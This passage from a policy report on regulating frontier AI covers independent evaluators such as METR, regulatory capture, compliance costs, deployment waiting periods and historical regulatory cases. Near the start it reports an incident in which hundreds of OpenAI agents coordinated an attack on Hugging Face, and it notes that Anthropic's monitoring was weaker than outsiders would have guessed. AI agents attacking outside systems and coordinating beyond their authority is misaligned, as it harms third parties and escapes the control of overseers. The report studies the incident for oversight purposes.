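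Ranking companies by how many incidents they disclose would be a mistake. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of records and published embarrassing results, while a company that searched none would have found nothing to disclose. Any rule that punishes disclosed incidents more than undisclosed ones will discourage companies from looking for incidents.

### What outside checking adds

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine how its agents had behaved in the Hugging Face attack. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that they found about 700 agents had taken part directly. People had previously believed it was one or two. Some 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The correction matters because several hundred agents cooperating is a much bigger problem than a single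 agent going too far.

However, the investigation was small. Three people worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and concentrated on the events of July 7 to 13, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reproduces METR's statement of its scope. That left little time to examine the weeks in which OpenAI might have prevented the attack.

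Outside investigators also depend on employees who will talk to them. In early October, news emerged that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, including Tomek Korbak, METR's technical contact for the investigation. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired because of how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct in handling information, and did not link the dismissals to METR. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, found nothing concrete to settle the matter. Whatever the reason, other employees might now be afraid to answer an auditor's questions. A law could reduce that fear by protecting staff who give information to an authorised evaluator, as whistleblower laws protect those who go to a regulator.

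METR has reviewed Anthropic more often, with increasing access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report of August 2026. Anthropic could veto or redact their review, but redacted nothing. The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing goals their developers did not intend), but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have guessed.

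METR published two further reviews on November 5, based on much more private data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also found it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Five days later Anthropic said it had met that threshold, though it based this on what it expected from future models.

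Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern, and anyone who worries about the lead over China should share it, because a public account of how Anthropic speeds up its research would help its rivals. But Anthropic could give the same reason for hiding embarrassing evidence, and outsiders can't tell whether it did. One solution is to publish the redacted version and give the full report to a public body with secure facilities, which could check whether the redactions were justified.

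### Embedded evaluators as a remedy

Anthropic began putting Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators into practice with METR in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with Accenture and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. Evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally.

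The terms are clearly better than those of the August report's first review. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish and can require redactions only in certain categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models work. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

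Karpf doubts that embedded evaluators will work without government backing. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but banks admit supervisors because the law requires it. Karpf also asks who will pay the evaluators. If they earn far less than the engineers they work beside, he argues, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, and if they earn as much, the money will probably come from people invested in Anthropic's success. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. He also cites SE Gyges, who argues that METR is too small and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has.

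These are good objections to a voluntary scheme, and Amodei partly accepts them by asking governments to require the same of every frontier company. They are weaker against a carefully designed legal scheme. An agency could charge the companies a fee, use it to pay the evaluators, assign evaluators to companies, and bar them from working for a company for, say, two years after assessing it. It could also make it an offence to withdraw access. Even then, somebody would have to act on the evaluators' findings, because an evaluator such as METR can publish a warning about a model but cannot stop its release.

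Embedded evaluators would have been well placed to notice the messages left by OpenAI's agents in late May, but OpenAI's own team noticed them and the test continued. The Decoder reports that METR also wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. With a log, an evaluator who joined in June could have asked what the company had done about the May messages.

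### The charge of regulatory capture

Companies can capture regulation by getting a strict rule that hurts their competitors more than themselves, or by keeping rules so weak that the companies remain in charge. David Sacks accused Anthropic of the first in October 2025, when he wrote on X that it was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". A year later he objected that its draft bill would reach start-ups. Karpf worries more about weak rules, as does Noah (2026) in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*. Noah thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to decide what the rules should be.

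Sacks's charge fits the draft bill's low compute threshold better than it fits Anthropic's other proposals. A waiting period before using a much stronger model mainly restrains the company with the strongest model and gives smaller rivals time to catch up. The effect of limiting the whole industry's rate of progress is less clear, because such a limit could protect the leader if it kept every company in its current position.

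Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would make other companies adopt testing and auditing practices that Anthropic already has. That is a reason to examine the proposals closely, but it doesn't make them wrong. If a practice reduces danger, a country may want every developer to follow it, including those that will find it expensive. The draft bill's provision letting evaluators certify themselves is better evidence for Karpf's view, since it would have left even the leading companies with little outside control. The bill could therefore have burdened start-ups while doing little to constrain Anthropic.

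Research on capture in AI policy gives more support to the fear of weak rules. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts. Fifteen described companies influencing which problems governments put on the agenda, and 13 described direct advocacy. The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. These interviews show what informed people worry about, but they don't measure how often capture happens.

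Time reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials not to treat general-purpose systems like its own as inherently high-risk, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for global regulation. The final AI Act did not treat them that way, although it created separate duties for general-purpose models.

The drafting of the EU's code of practice raised similar concerns. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, complained in 2025 that model developers had privileged access to the drafters through their own workshops. Early drafts required developers of the most advanced models to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, but a later draft made this optional. The companies may have caused this change, or the drafters may have decided that other parts of EU law should cover discrimination. The companies did not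 get everything they wanted, because the final code kept independent evaluation and Meta refused to sign it.

Both camps have also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025. It favours a single national framework over state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an opposing group that Brad Carson helps lead. The New York Times reported the same month that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections.

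The donations show that large AI companies disagree about regulation, so it is misleading to treat "the industry" as wanting one thing. They also show that a company's pledges alone are not enough to judge it by. Brockman signed the White House Accord, which allows for future laws, while backing a group that campaigned against the sponsor of a state safety law.

### Recognising capture in a draft

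A company may support a rule for selfish reasons, good reasons or both, so its support proves little about the rule. The rule's text is a better guide. One useful check is what the rule's main supporters would have to change to comply. If they already do everything it requires and their competitors don't, the drafter should be able to explain how each requirement reduces a danger. The same applies to any requirement that imposes a large fixed cost, such as an annual audit, on companies far behind the frontier.

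A rule that is too weak may leave the company in control of the outside check, as the White House Accord does, or set a procedure that favours the company, as Anthropic's October draft did. A federal bill may also cancel state laws without replacing them with an equivalent duty.

Comparing successive drafts of a rule often reveals more than reading the final text. A reader can look for duties that became optional, deadlines that disappeared and exemptions that fit only one or two companies, then check published comments to see who asked for those changes. Some changes will have good explanations. An exemption for small developers may protect competition, and a narrower duty may be easier to enforce. Regulatory capture becomes a more likely explanation if nobody will publicly explain a change that saves a lot of money for a company that helped write the rule.

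## Estimating what a rule costs in money and months

An AI rule can impose costs in four ways. Developers have to pay for the staff, tests and auditors it requires. A test or review may delay a release, which loses the developer sales. The rule may also slow the research that leads to later models, and the delay compounds when AI does part of that research. Finally, a rule on the schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI may lead some of them to use it less.

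The race claim compares the delay a rule causes with the lead over rivals, and both are measured in months. Many estimates of the burden of AI rules are in dollars or hours of staff time, so anyone using them in that argument has to convert them to months first.

### From dollars to days

The blogger Scott Alexander attempted such an estimate in November 2025, in the Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He started with the testing that bills like California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act called for. The non-profits METR and Apollo Research already did similar tests, and he guessed that METR spent $5 million a year and Apollo $15 million. He allowed $25 million for companies because they pay higher salaries.

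Alexander expected the training run for OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add at most a thousandth of that. People who worked at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1% of training costs as an estimate for compliance. He added perhaps another 1% for rules that safety campaigners might ask for next, such as outside audits and devices that report a chip's location. The United States had about ten times as much computing power as China, so a 2% rise in costs would cut its advantage to about 9.8 times.

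Alexander also estimated that a tenfold advantage in computing power was worth one to two years, so the loss can be expressed in days. If a tenfold advantage is worth a time *T*, budgets are fixed, and every equal percentage increase in computing power buys the same amount of time, then a rule that raises costs by a share *x* causes a delay of about *T* × log₁₀(1 + *x*). A 2% rise would cause a delay of three to six days. If his first estimate of 1% were ten times too low, the delay from a 10% rise would still be only 15 to 30 days.

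The compute ratio has held up fairly well. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, put the American advantage at about nine to one in October. The price of the training run looks much less reliable. By Kaplan's figures, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below 10²⁶ operations, an amount of compute that costs about $110 million at $2 per chip-hour. Testing for $25 million would add 23% to that cost.

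However, the final training run is a poor basis for comparison, because developers also spend heavily on experiments, staff and unsuccessful runs. Anthropic's revenue and operating loss in 2025 imply that it spent about $12.6 billion that year. Tests costing $25 million would have been 0.2% of this, so Alexander's conclusion holds for the largest companies even if his figure for the run was far too high. A developer at the state laws' revenue threshold of $500 million would spend 5% of its revenue on the same tests.

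The 1% figure is the weakest part of the estimate. It is based on the impressions of a few unnamed insiders, and it counts delay as if it were just another expense.

### Other estimates of compliance costs

The cost of a law is what it adds to companies' existing spending. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, noted that leading developers already published some of what the California and New York bills would require. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers developments up to June 2026, found that the state proposals that became law were the modest ones that mirrored industry practice. For a company that already tests its models and publishes a safety framework, the added cost will mostly be for lawyers, record-keeping and reports.

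Government estimates may still be too low. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, warned that AI rules could cost billions of dollars across the economy. Rinehart studied new rules under California's privacy law and a proposed federal reporting rule for AI developers. He asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers at affected companies and estimate the hours of work in the first year and afterwards. Their estimates were consistently much higher than the official figures.

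This is weak evidence, since a chatbot acting as a compliance officer has no payroll records to consult. Rinehart's later article on the RAISE Act, AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, describes the results more mildly, saying the chatbots' figures were often similar to the official ones but higher for ongoing costs. Higher ongoing costs are plausible, because it is easy to budget for writing a policy and forget the cost of updating it every year. But even if the true figure were ten times the $25 million estimate, it would be only about 2% of what Anthropic spent in 2025.

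### Why money understates the cost of waiting

A compliance budget leaves out the revenue a company loses while it waits. Suppose, using an invented figure, that a new model would bring in $500 million a month more than the one it replaces. A 30-day review would cost the developer up to $500 million in sales, or 20 times the $25 million it might spend on tests. Some customers would buy a month later anyway, but others might go to a competitor.

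Spending more does not always shorten the delay a rule causes. A developer can get through a required list of tests faster by hiring more testers and running several tests at once, but it cannot shorten a required wait of sixty calendar days.

A rule can cause a long delay while costing the developer very little. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. In their example, a company uses 64% for this and 19% to serve customers. Under a 15% cap, it would have to move most of its research chips to other work, including serving customers, so its revenue might rise in the short term. Yet they estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay the "intelligence explosion" (very rapid progress once AI automates AI research) by about a year. They call this a rough estimate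 and say they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal.

A rule can also cost a developer money without delaying new capabilities. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and research on new capabilities. If the extra computing power for safety comes from customers, the developer loses business but new capabilities arrive on the same dates. If it comes from capability research, they arrive later. In the main version of the model, taking the computing power from customers and doing more of the safety work early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 14%. Those percentages depend on Gan's assumptions, but the distinction is useful for anyone drafting a rule on safety research, because it suggests that the rule could avoid delays by having developers take the computing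 power from customers.

A rule's effect also depends on whether it takes a fixed share of computing power or slows the growth of computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the length of task that AI can complete, so progress that would have taken one year takes two. A safety rule that adds 2% to costs once would not have this effect, but a rule that made it much harder to build data centres might. The model assumes that AI cannot set off runaway progress through better software alone, which the paper acknowledges is contestable.

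### How a wait turns into a delay

Amodei wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much stronger model to improve later ones. During the wait, engineers can continue their research with the previous model, so they lose only the extra speed the new model would have given them.

Let *L* be the length of the wait, and let *r* be the speed of research with the new model divided by its speed with the old one. If the next model takes longer to develop than the wait lasts, the time lost is *L* × (1 − 1/*r*). With a 60-day wait and a model that doubles the speed of research, the team spends 60 days on work that would have taken 30, so it loses 30 days. If the new model makes research only 25% faster, the team loses 12 days. On this simple account, the time lost to one wait can never exceed the length of the wait.

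The losses add up, however, because the rule applies to every new model. If four generations in a row each doubled the speed of research, a 60-day wait for each would delay a distant milestone by 120 days in total. The delay depends heavily on how much AI contributes to AI research. If new models made no difference to the speed of research, the waits would not delay the milestone.

AI already appears to speed up AI research considerably. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this means AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. At that rate, a company that stopped using any AI for research would lose about 25 days of progress over 60 days. A waiting period takes away only the newest model, so for now a company would lose less than this during each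 wait.

The wording of a rule can also change the delay. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a waiting period that starts when the developer files a digital fingerprint of a model version with an auditor. The developer can keep training the model and file newer versions during the wait, so it would usually have a fairly recent version it could use. Blocking training during the wait would cause a longer delay, but annawang argues that it would also give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

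AdamYedidia (2026) explains in *Dwarkesh on public model release* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wants the waiting period to start only when the public gets the model. Patel reasons that a model too risky to release is certainly too risky to use for building its successor. If a company took 45 days to prepare a release, a 60-day wait would become 105 days. In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested a much longer wait in *How to pace the US frontier*, with companies allowed to use a model for AI research only after perhaps nine months.

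### What the modelling predicts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has used its model of AI progress to estimate how much a waiting period would delay two milestones. Lifland (2026) reports the results in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The first milestone is AI that matches the best human AI researchers and can fully automate their work, and the second is AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about 2 months and the second by about 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted would delay the first by about 2 weeks and the second by about 4 weeks if it stayed in force throughout.

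Parekh reports that Anthropic has also postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This is longer than the 14-day wait, but Lifland estimates that it would delay dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, or slightly more, since he thinks the model behind this estimate understates the effect a little. Research continues during the postponement, so the company can improve its methods and then start a better training run.

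Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same model separately and looked at a later milestone, superintelligence, in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Later milestones |
|---|---|---|
| One training run postponed by six weeks | 2 to 3 days, for "dangerous capabilities" in general | No separate estimate |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | Nearly all white-collar work: about 4 weeks. Superintelligence: 37 days |
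| 60-day wait | About 2 months | Nearly all white-collar work: about 3.5 months. Superintelligence: 126 days |
| 90-day wait | About 2 months | Nearly all white-collar work: about 5 months |

A much cruder calculation gives a similar answer for the 14-day wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that there will be six more generations of Claude once AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days. If each generation doubled the speed of research, half of that time, or 42 days, would be lost progress. The modelled figure is 37 days. The match is partly luck, because nobody knows how much each generation will add to the speed of research.

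All these figures are very uncertain. Lifland's are medians of wide distributions, and he generously assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by making many small improvements, and the real delay could be much shorter. Gould and Bostock's results aren't independent support, since any mistake in the AI Futures model would affect them too.

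The forecasts behind the model have also changed quickly. In August the most bullish member of the AI Futures group gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research before 2029. By November the whole group thought this would probably happen in 2027, mainly because of METR's findings. If they now overestimate how much AI speeds up research, they probably overestimate the effect of a waiting period too. But the group wants a pause and considers 60 to 90 days too short, so it has no obvious motive to exaggerate the effect of such a wait.

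*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), also from the AI Futures Project, concludes that a cap on computing power slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect in the long term. The project would prefer both. For a legislator worried about the lead over China, this means a 60-day wait may reduce that lead only a little in the rule's first few months and considerably more later, when AI is doing most of the research.

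### Laws on the businesses that use AI

Alexander was more worried about laws like Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which mostly affected the users of AI. Under that act, an employer, school or hospital that used AI to help make important decisions would have had to assess each year whether the system discriminated unlawfully. It would also have had to tell people about the AI and let them appeal decisions. The cost would have fallen on a very large number of organisations, many without a legal department. Alexander feared that some would not adopt AI at all, and thought China was most likely to get ahead in adoption.

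That act never took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes its replacement, SB 26-189, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14, 2026, weeks before the original was due to start. The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, it drops the yearly assessments and the general duty of care. Businesses must still keep records and tell people when they use such tools, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation. Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers* adds that people can ask for a human to reconsider a decision.

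The replacement is lighter, but Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that it covers more financial and healthcare organisations.

The new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, but it may not be enforceable then. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* explains that xAI sued over the original act, that the federal government joined the suit, and that the attorney general must issue detailed rules by the same date. Under a court order that LawFuel described in June, enforcement of the new law must wait until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block it. xAI has until 28 days after the state finishes its rules to file that request. Businesses must therefore prepare for the law without knowing exactly what it covers or when enforcement will begin.

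There are few good figures for what such laws cost. Rinehart (2025), in *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, used four language models to estimate that AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions, would cost each affected company $2 million to $6 million over ten years. If 10,000 companies had to comply, the total would be $2 billion to $6 billion a year. Six frontier developers that each spent $25 million on testing would pay $150 million. Rinehart's figures have the same weakness as his earlier ones, but even a tenth of his estimate would exceed the developers' total because so many more businesses would have to comply.

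Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argues that differing state laws will make a coffee shop owner hesitate to use AI to expand across state lines. This is plausible, but it is an example rather than a measurement. These laws may also help people wrongly refused a loan or a job by an AI system, and may lead some customers to trust AI more. The cost of a law like Colorado's is no evidence that testing frontier models is expensive, because a coffee shop doesn't have to test whether its chatbot could help make a biological weapon.

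### What a rule might save

A rule can also save time. Alexander argues that governments overreact after disasters, and that even a small AI accident could affect the industry the way the September 11, 2001 attacks affected aviation. Modest rules now might prevent both the accident and the harsher rules that would follow. An accident can delay a developer even without a new law, as when OpenAI paused training on its most capable models in September.

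If an accident would lead the government to halt frontier development for six months, a rule could save time by making that halt less likely. By the earlier calculation, a rule that raises training costs by 2% would delay progress by three to six days. It would make up for that delay if it reduced the chance of a halt by two or three percentage points. A waiting period that delayed progress by two months would have to reduce the chance by about 33 percentage points, so it would need a stronger justification, such as preventing the accident itself.

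Security rules might also save time. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased models from theft, and Alexander points out that measures that stop an AI system from getting out can also keep Chinese spies from getting in. If such a rule prevented one theft, it could preserve more of the lead than is lost to paperwork. But SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, so the time saved depends on whether disclosure leads companies to improve their security.

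Nobody has measured how much a given rule reduces the chance of an accident, or what an accident would cost. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes a way to estimate the cost of an accident. The federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter wants it to require the same for the most severe AI risks. Those prices would be rough, but a legislator could compare them with the compliance costs, which are also rough.

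## What regulation did to earlier industries

Most estimates of what AI rules will cost are forecasts, but economists have had years to measure the effects of older rules. They have good evidence that some reduced innovation. Examples of rules that made a country lose its lead in an industry are much harder to find, although people often blame rules for such losses.

### French firms near the 50-employee line

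When a French firm reaches 50 employees, it must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee and take on several other duties. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), compared patenting by firms above and below this threshold, using records on 182,347 firms from 1994 to 2007.

Bigger firms are generally more likely to patent, but the share that do drops suddenly among firms with just under 50 employees, probably because a successful invention could make them grow past that threshold. To check this, the economists looked at exporters whose foreign markets grew for reasons outside their control. A 10% larger market normally led to about 1.1% more patents, but the increase was much smaller for firms with 45 to 49 employees.

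Aghion and colleagues estimate that the labor duties French firms take on at 50 employees act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%, equivalent to cutting annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. They directly observed a drop in innovation among firms just below the threshold, but the 5.7% depends on their model of how firms decide what to spend on research. They found little effect on the most cited or most original patents. They argue that a firm willing to take on the extra duties wants an invention big enough to help it grow well past the threshold. They did not count any benefits to workers.

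State AI laws with a $500 million revenue threshold might similarly discourage a company with $450 million in revenue from growing. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic passed that threshold long ago, so such an effect is more likely to protect them from challengers than to slow them down.

### Europe's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, gives people rights over data about them and lets regulators fine a company up to 4% of its annual revenue. It applies to any company that handles EU residents' data, wherever the company is based.

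Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2%. The apps that disappeared had few users, so losing them mattered little. The loss of new apps probably mattered more, because developers cannot reliably predict which apps will succeed. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the research, puts the fall in successful new apps at more than 40%. Janßen and colleagues estimate that GDPR would reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run, not counting any gain in privacy.

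They also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. This supports the view that the law caused at least part of the decline, but how much is less certain because the law reached developers worldwide and left few unaffected apps for comparison. New apps also became rarer in Apple's store, so a change in Google's own policies is an unlikely explanation, but a general slowdown in the app market could have contributed. Since American developers faced the law too, the decline is not evidence that Europe lost ground to them.

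Research on investment bears more directly on the race claim because it compares Europe with the United States. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman studied venture capital deals between January 2014 and April 2019. INFORMS, which published their article, reports in the press release *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) that monthly deals in EU start-ups fell by 26.1% relative to American ones. The relative fall was about 31% for start-ups that depended heavily on data and 34% for early-stage deals.

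An American investment boom unrelated to GDPR could explain some of that gap. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by also comparing data-heavy industries with others on both sides of the Atlantic. In Europe's data-heavy industries, it found a 19.2% relative fall in funding rounds with American investors but no EU ones.

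*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises research on established companies, which found that GDPR lowered technology firms' profits by about 2.1%, with smaller firms hit hardest, and that EU companies cut the data they stored by 26% relative to American ones. The law was partly intended to reduce data storage, so not all of that reduction is a loss. Johnson's review of the field, *Economic research on privacy regulation* (2023), concludes that most but not all studies document harm to companies. Benefits to consumers are harder to measure, although some studies found improvements in privacy.

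There is therefore fairly strong evidence that Europe lost some start-ups and investment because of GDPR. But GDPR governs how almost every company handles personal data, so its nearest equivalent in AI is a law like Colorado's original act, not a testing requirement for five or six developers.

### American satellites after 1999

In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite failed. Two American manufacturers, Loral and Hughes, allegedly helped China find the causes of this failure and an earlier one, and some in Congress feared that their advice had also improved Chinese missiles. In 1998 Congress passed a law putting commercial satellites back under ITAR, the export rules for weapons, starting in 1999.

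The American share of satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63% in 1996–1998 to 41% in 2002–2005, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014). The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, estimated that foreign sales lost to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) averaged $588 million a year between 2003 and 2006. The Aerospace Industries Association calculated a much larger loss of $20.8 billion between 1999 and 2009, or about $2 billion a year, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *AIA*.

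A French manufacturer began to advertise "ITAR-free" satellites in 2002. In *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), the Departments of Defense and State told Congress that the law put American manufacturers at a disadvantage while "providing no noticeable benefit to national security". William Reinsch, a former export control official, said in Satellite Today's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011) that the market share was "permanently lost".

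That prediction was wrong. By 2013 the American share had reached 69%, higher than before 1999, while satellites were still under ITAR. Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, argues that the earlier fall had other causes too. The telecommunications crash of the early 2000s bankrupted several American satellite operators, which reduced orders. The industry also records revenue when a satellite is launched, usually at least three years after the sale, so some of the early decline came from satellites ordered before the rule changed. The first ITAR-free satellite appeared in the figures only in 2005, and the best-selling model turned out to contain American parts.

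ITAR probably did reduce American manufacturers' sales. *H200 A Perspective on Export Control Failures*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, adds that some smaller American component suppliers left the business. But the United States regained its lead before the government relaxed the rule in November 2014, and the relaxed rule still banned sales to China.

### British cars and the red flag

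Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited steam vehicles on public roads to 4 miles an hour, or 2 in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament wrote the Act for farm and haulage engines, some as heavy as 14 tons, that frightened horses and blocked narrow lanes. In 1878 it dropped the flag but kept the walker and the speed limits, which later applied to the first petrol cars. *Rhodri Marsden's Interesting Objects* quotes a writer who believed the Act "effectively stopped innovation in powered road transport in Britain" for more than 25 years.

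The dates give some support to this view, though there are no market shares from before the Act because there was no car market in 1865. Carl Benz built a working car in Germany in 1885. Edward Butler built one in Britain in 1888 and soon gave up developing it, complaining that the authorities would not allow it on the roads. The Daimler Motor Company started in Britain in January 1896, when manufacturers were already campaigning for a change in the law. Later that year Parliament exempted vehicles under three tons. By 1913 Britain made roughly 34,000 vehicles a year, against about 45,000 in France and more than 450,000 in the United States.

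Historians have other explanations for Britain's slow start. Efficient steam engines and cheap coal gave engineers less reason to work on petrol engines, and most large engineering firms stayed out of the new industry. Those that entered cared more about technical quality than about efficient production. These factors explain the enormous American lead of 1913 better than the law does, since it had stopped applying to cars 17 years earlier.

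Still, the Act probably did discourage inventors in the 1880s and early 1890s, because it is hard to develop a car that cannot legally exceed walking pace. Its worst fault was a definition broad enough to cover a technology Parliament had not imagined. An AI law that defines models by today's training methods could have the same fault.

### Encryption exports in the 1990s

For most of the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and generally let companies export only weakened versions. In 1995 a French student broke one of these in about eight days, using a network of ordinary office and university computers. The export limits gave foreign companies an opportunity to sell stronger products. In June 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made outside the United States, an increase of 149 in 18 months.

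CEPA believes that foreign companies were displacing American software makers until the government lifted its export restrictions on encryption, after which the Americans outcompeted them. This is plausible, but a count of products does not measure sales, and there are no good market share data from before and after the change. American companies also led the wider software industry throughout the decade, so they might have done well in encryption regardless of the export rules.

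The restrictions also did lasting harm to security. Many websites still accepted the weakened encryption in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could exploit it.

### When rules help an industry

The economist Michael Porter argued in the 1990s that strict environmental rules can make companies more competitive. According to the Porter hypothesis, a company often overlooks ways to save money until a rule makes it study its waste. If the rule sets a goal and leaves the method open, the gains from savings and new products may exceed the cost of complying.

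Tests of the hypothesis suggest that rules can stimulate innovation, but give much weaker support to the claim that they usually pay for themselves. Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer found in 1997 that American industries whose pollution-control costs rose went on to spend more on research but did not produce more patents. A 2011 study by Paul Lanoie and colleagues covered about 4,200 factories and other facilities in seven countries. Those under stricter environmental policy did more research, which improved their business results, but not by enough to offset the direct cost of the policy.

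Aghion and colleagues cite research by Viral Acharya and others, who found that American states produced more innovation after making it harder to dismiss workers. One explanation is that employees put more effort into new ideas when their employer can't fire them and keep the rewards. This is consistent with the French results, because protection against dismissal changes what employees do, whereas a cost that begins at 50 employees mainly gives a firm a reason to stay small.

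Safety rules can also help an industry by creating demand. In the 1880s Germany and several other European countries banned American pork, citing parasites. Germany lifted its ban in 1891 after Congress introduced federal inspection, although the threat of American duties on German sugar also helped. American aviation companies lobbied for the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which required pilots to be licensed and aircraft to be certified, because they thought too few people would fly without it. Passenger numbers then grew quickly, partly because of better aircraft and government airmail contracts.

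AI rules might work the same way if hospitals and banks aren't buying models because they can't judge the models' safety themselves. The extra sales would give developers more money for research but would not shorten a compulsory wait before a release.

### Europe's technology gap and the Brussels effect

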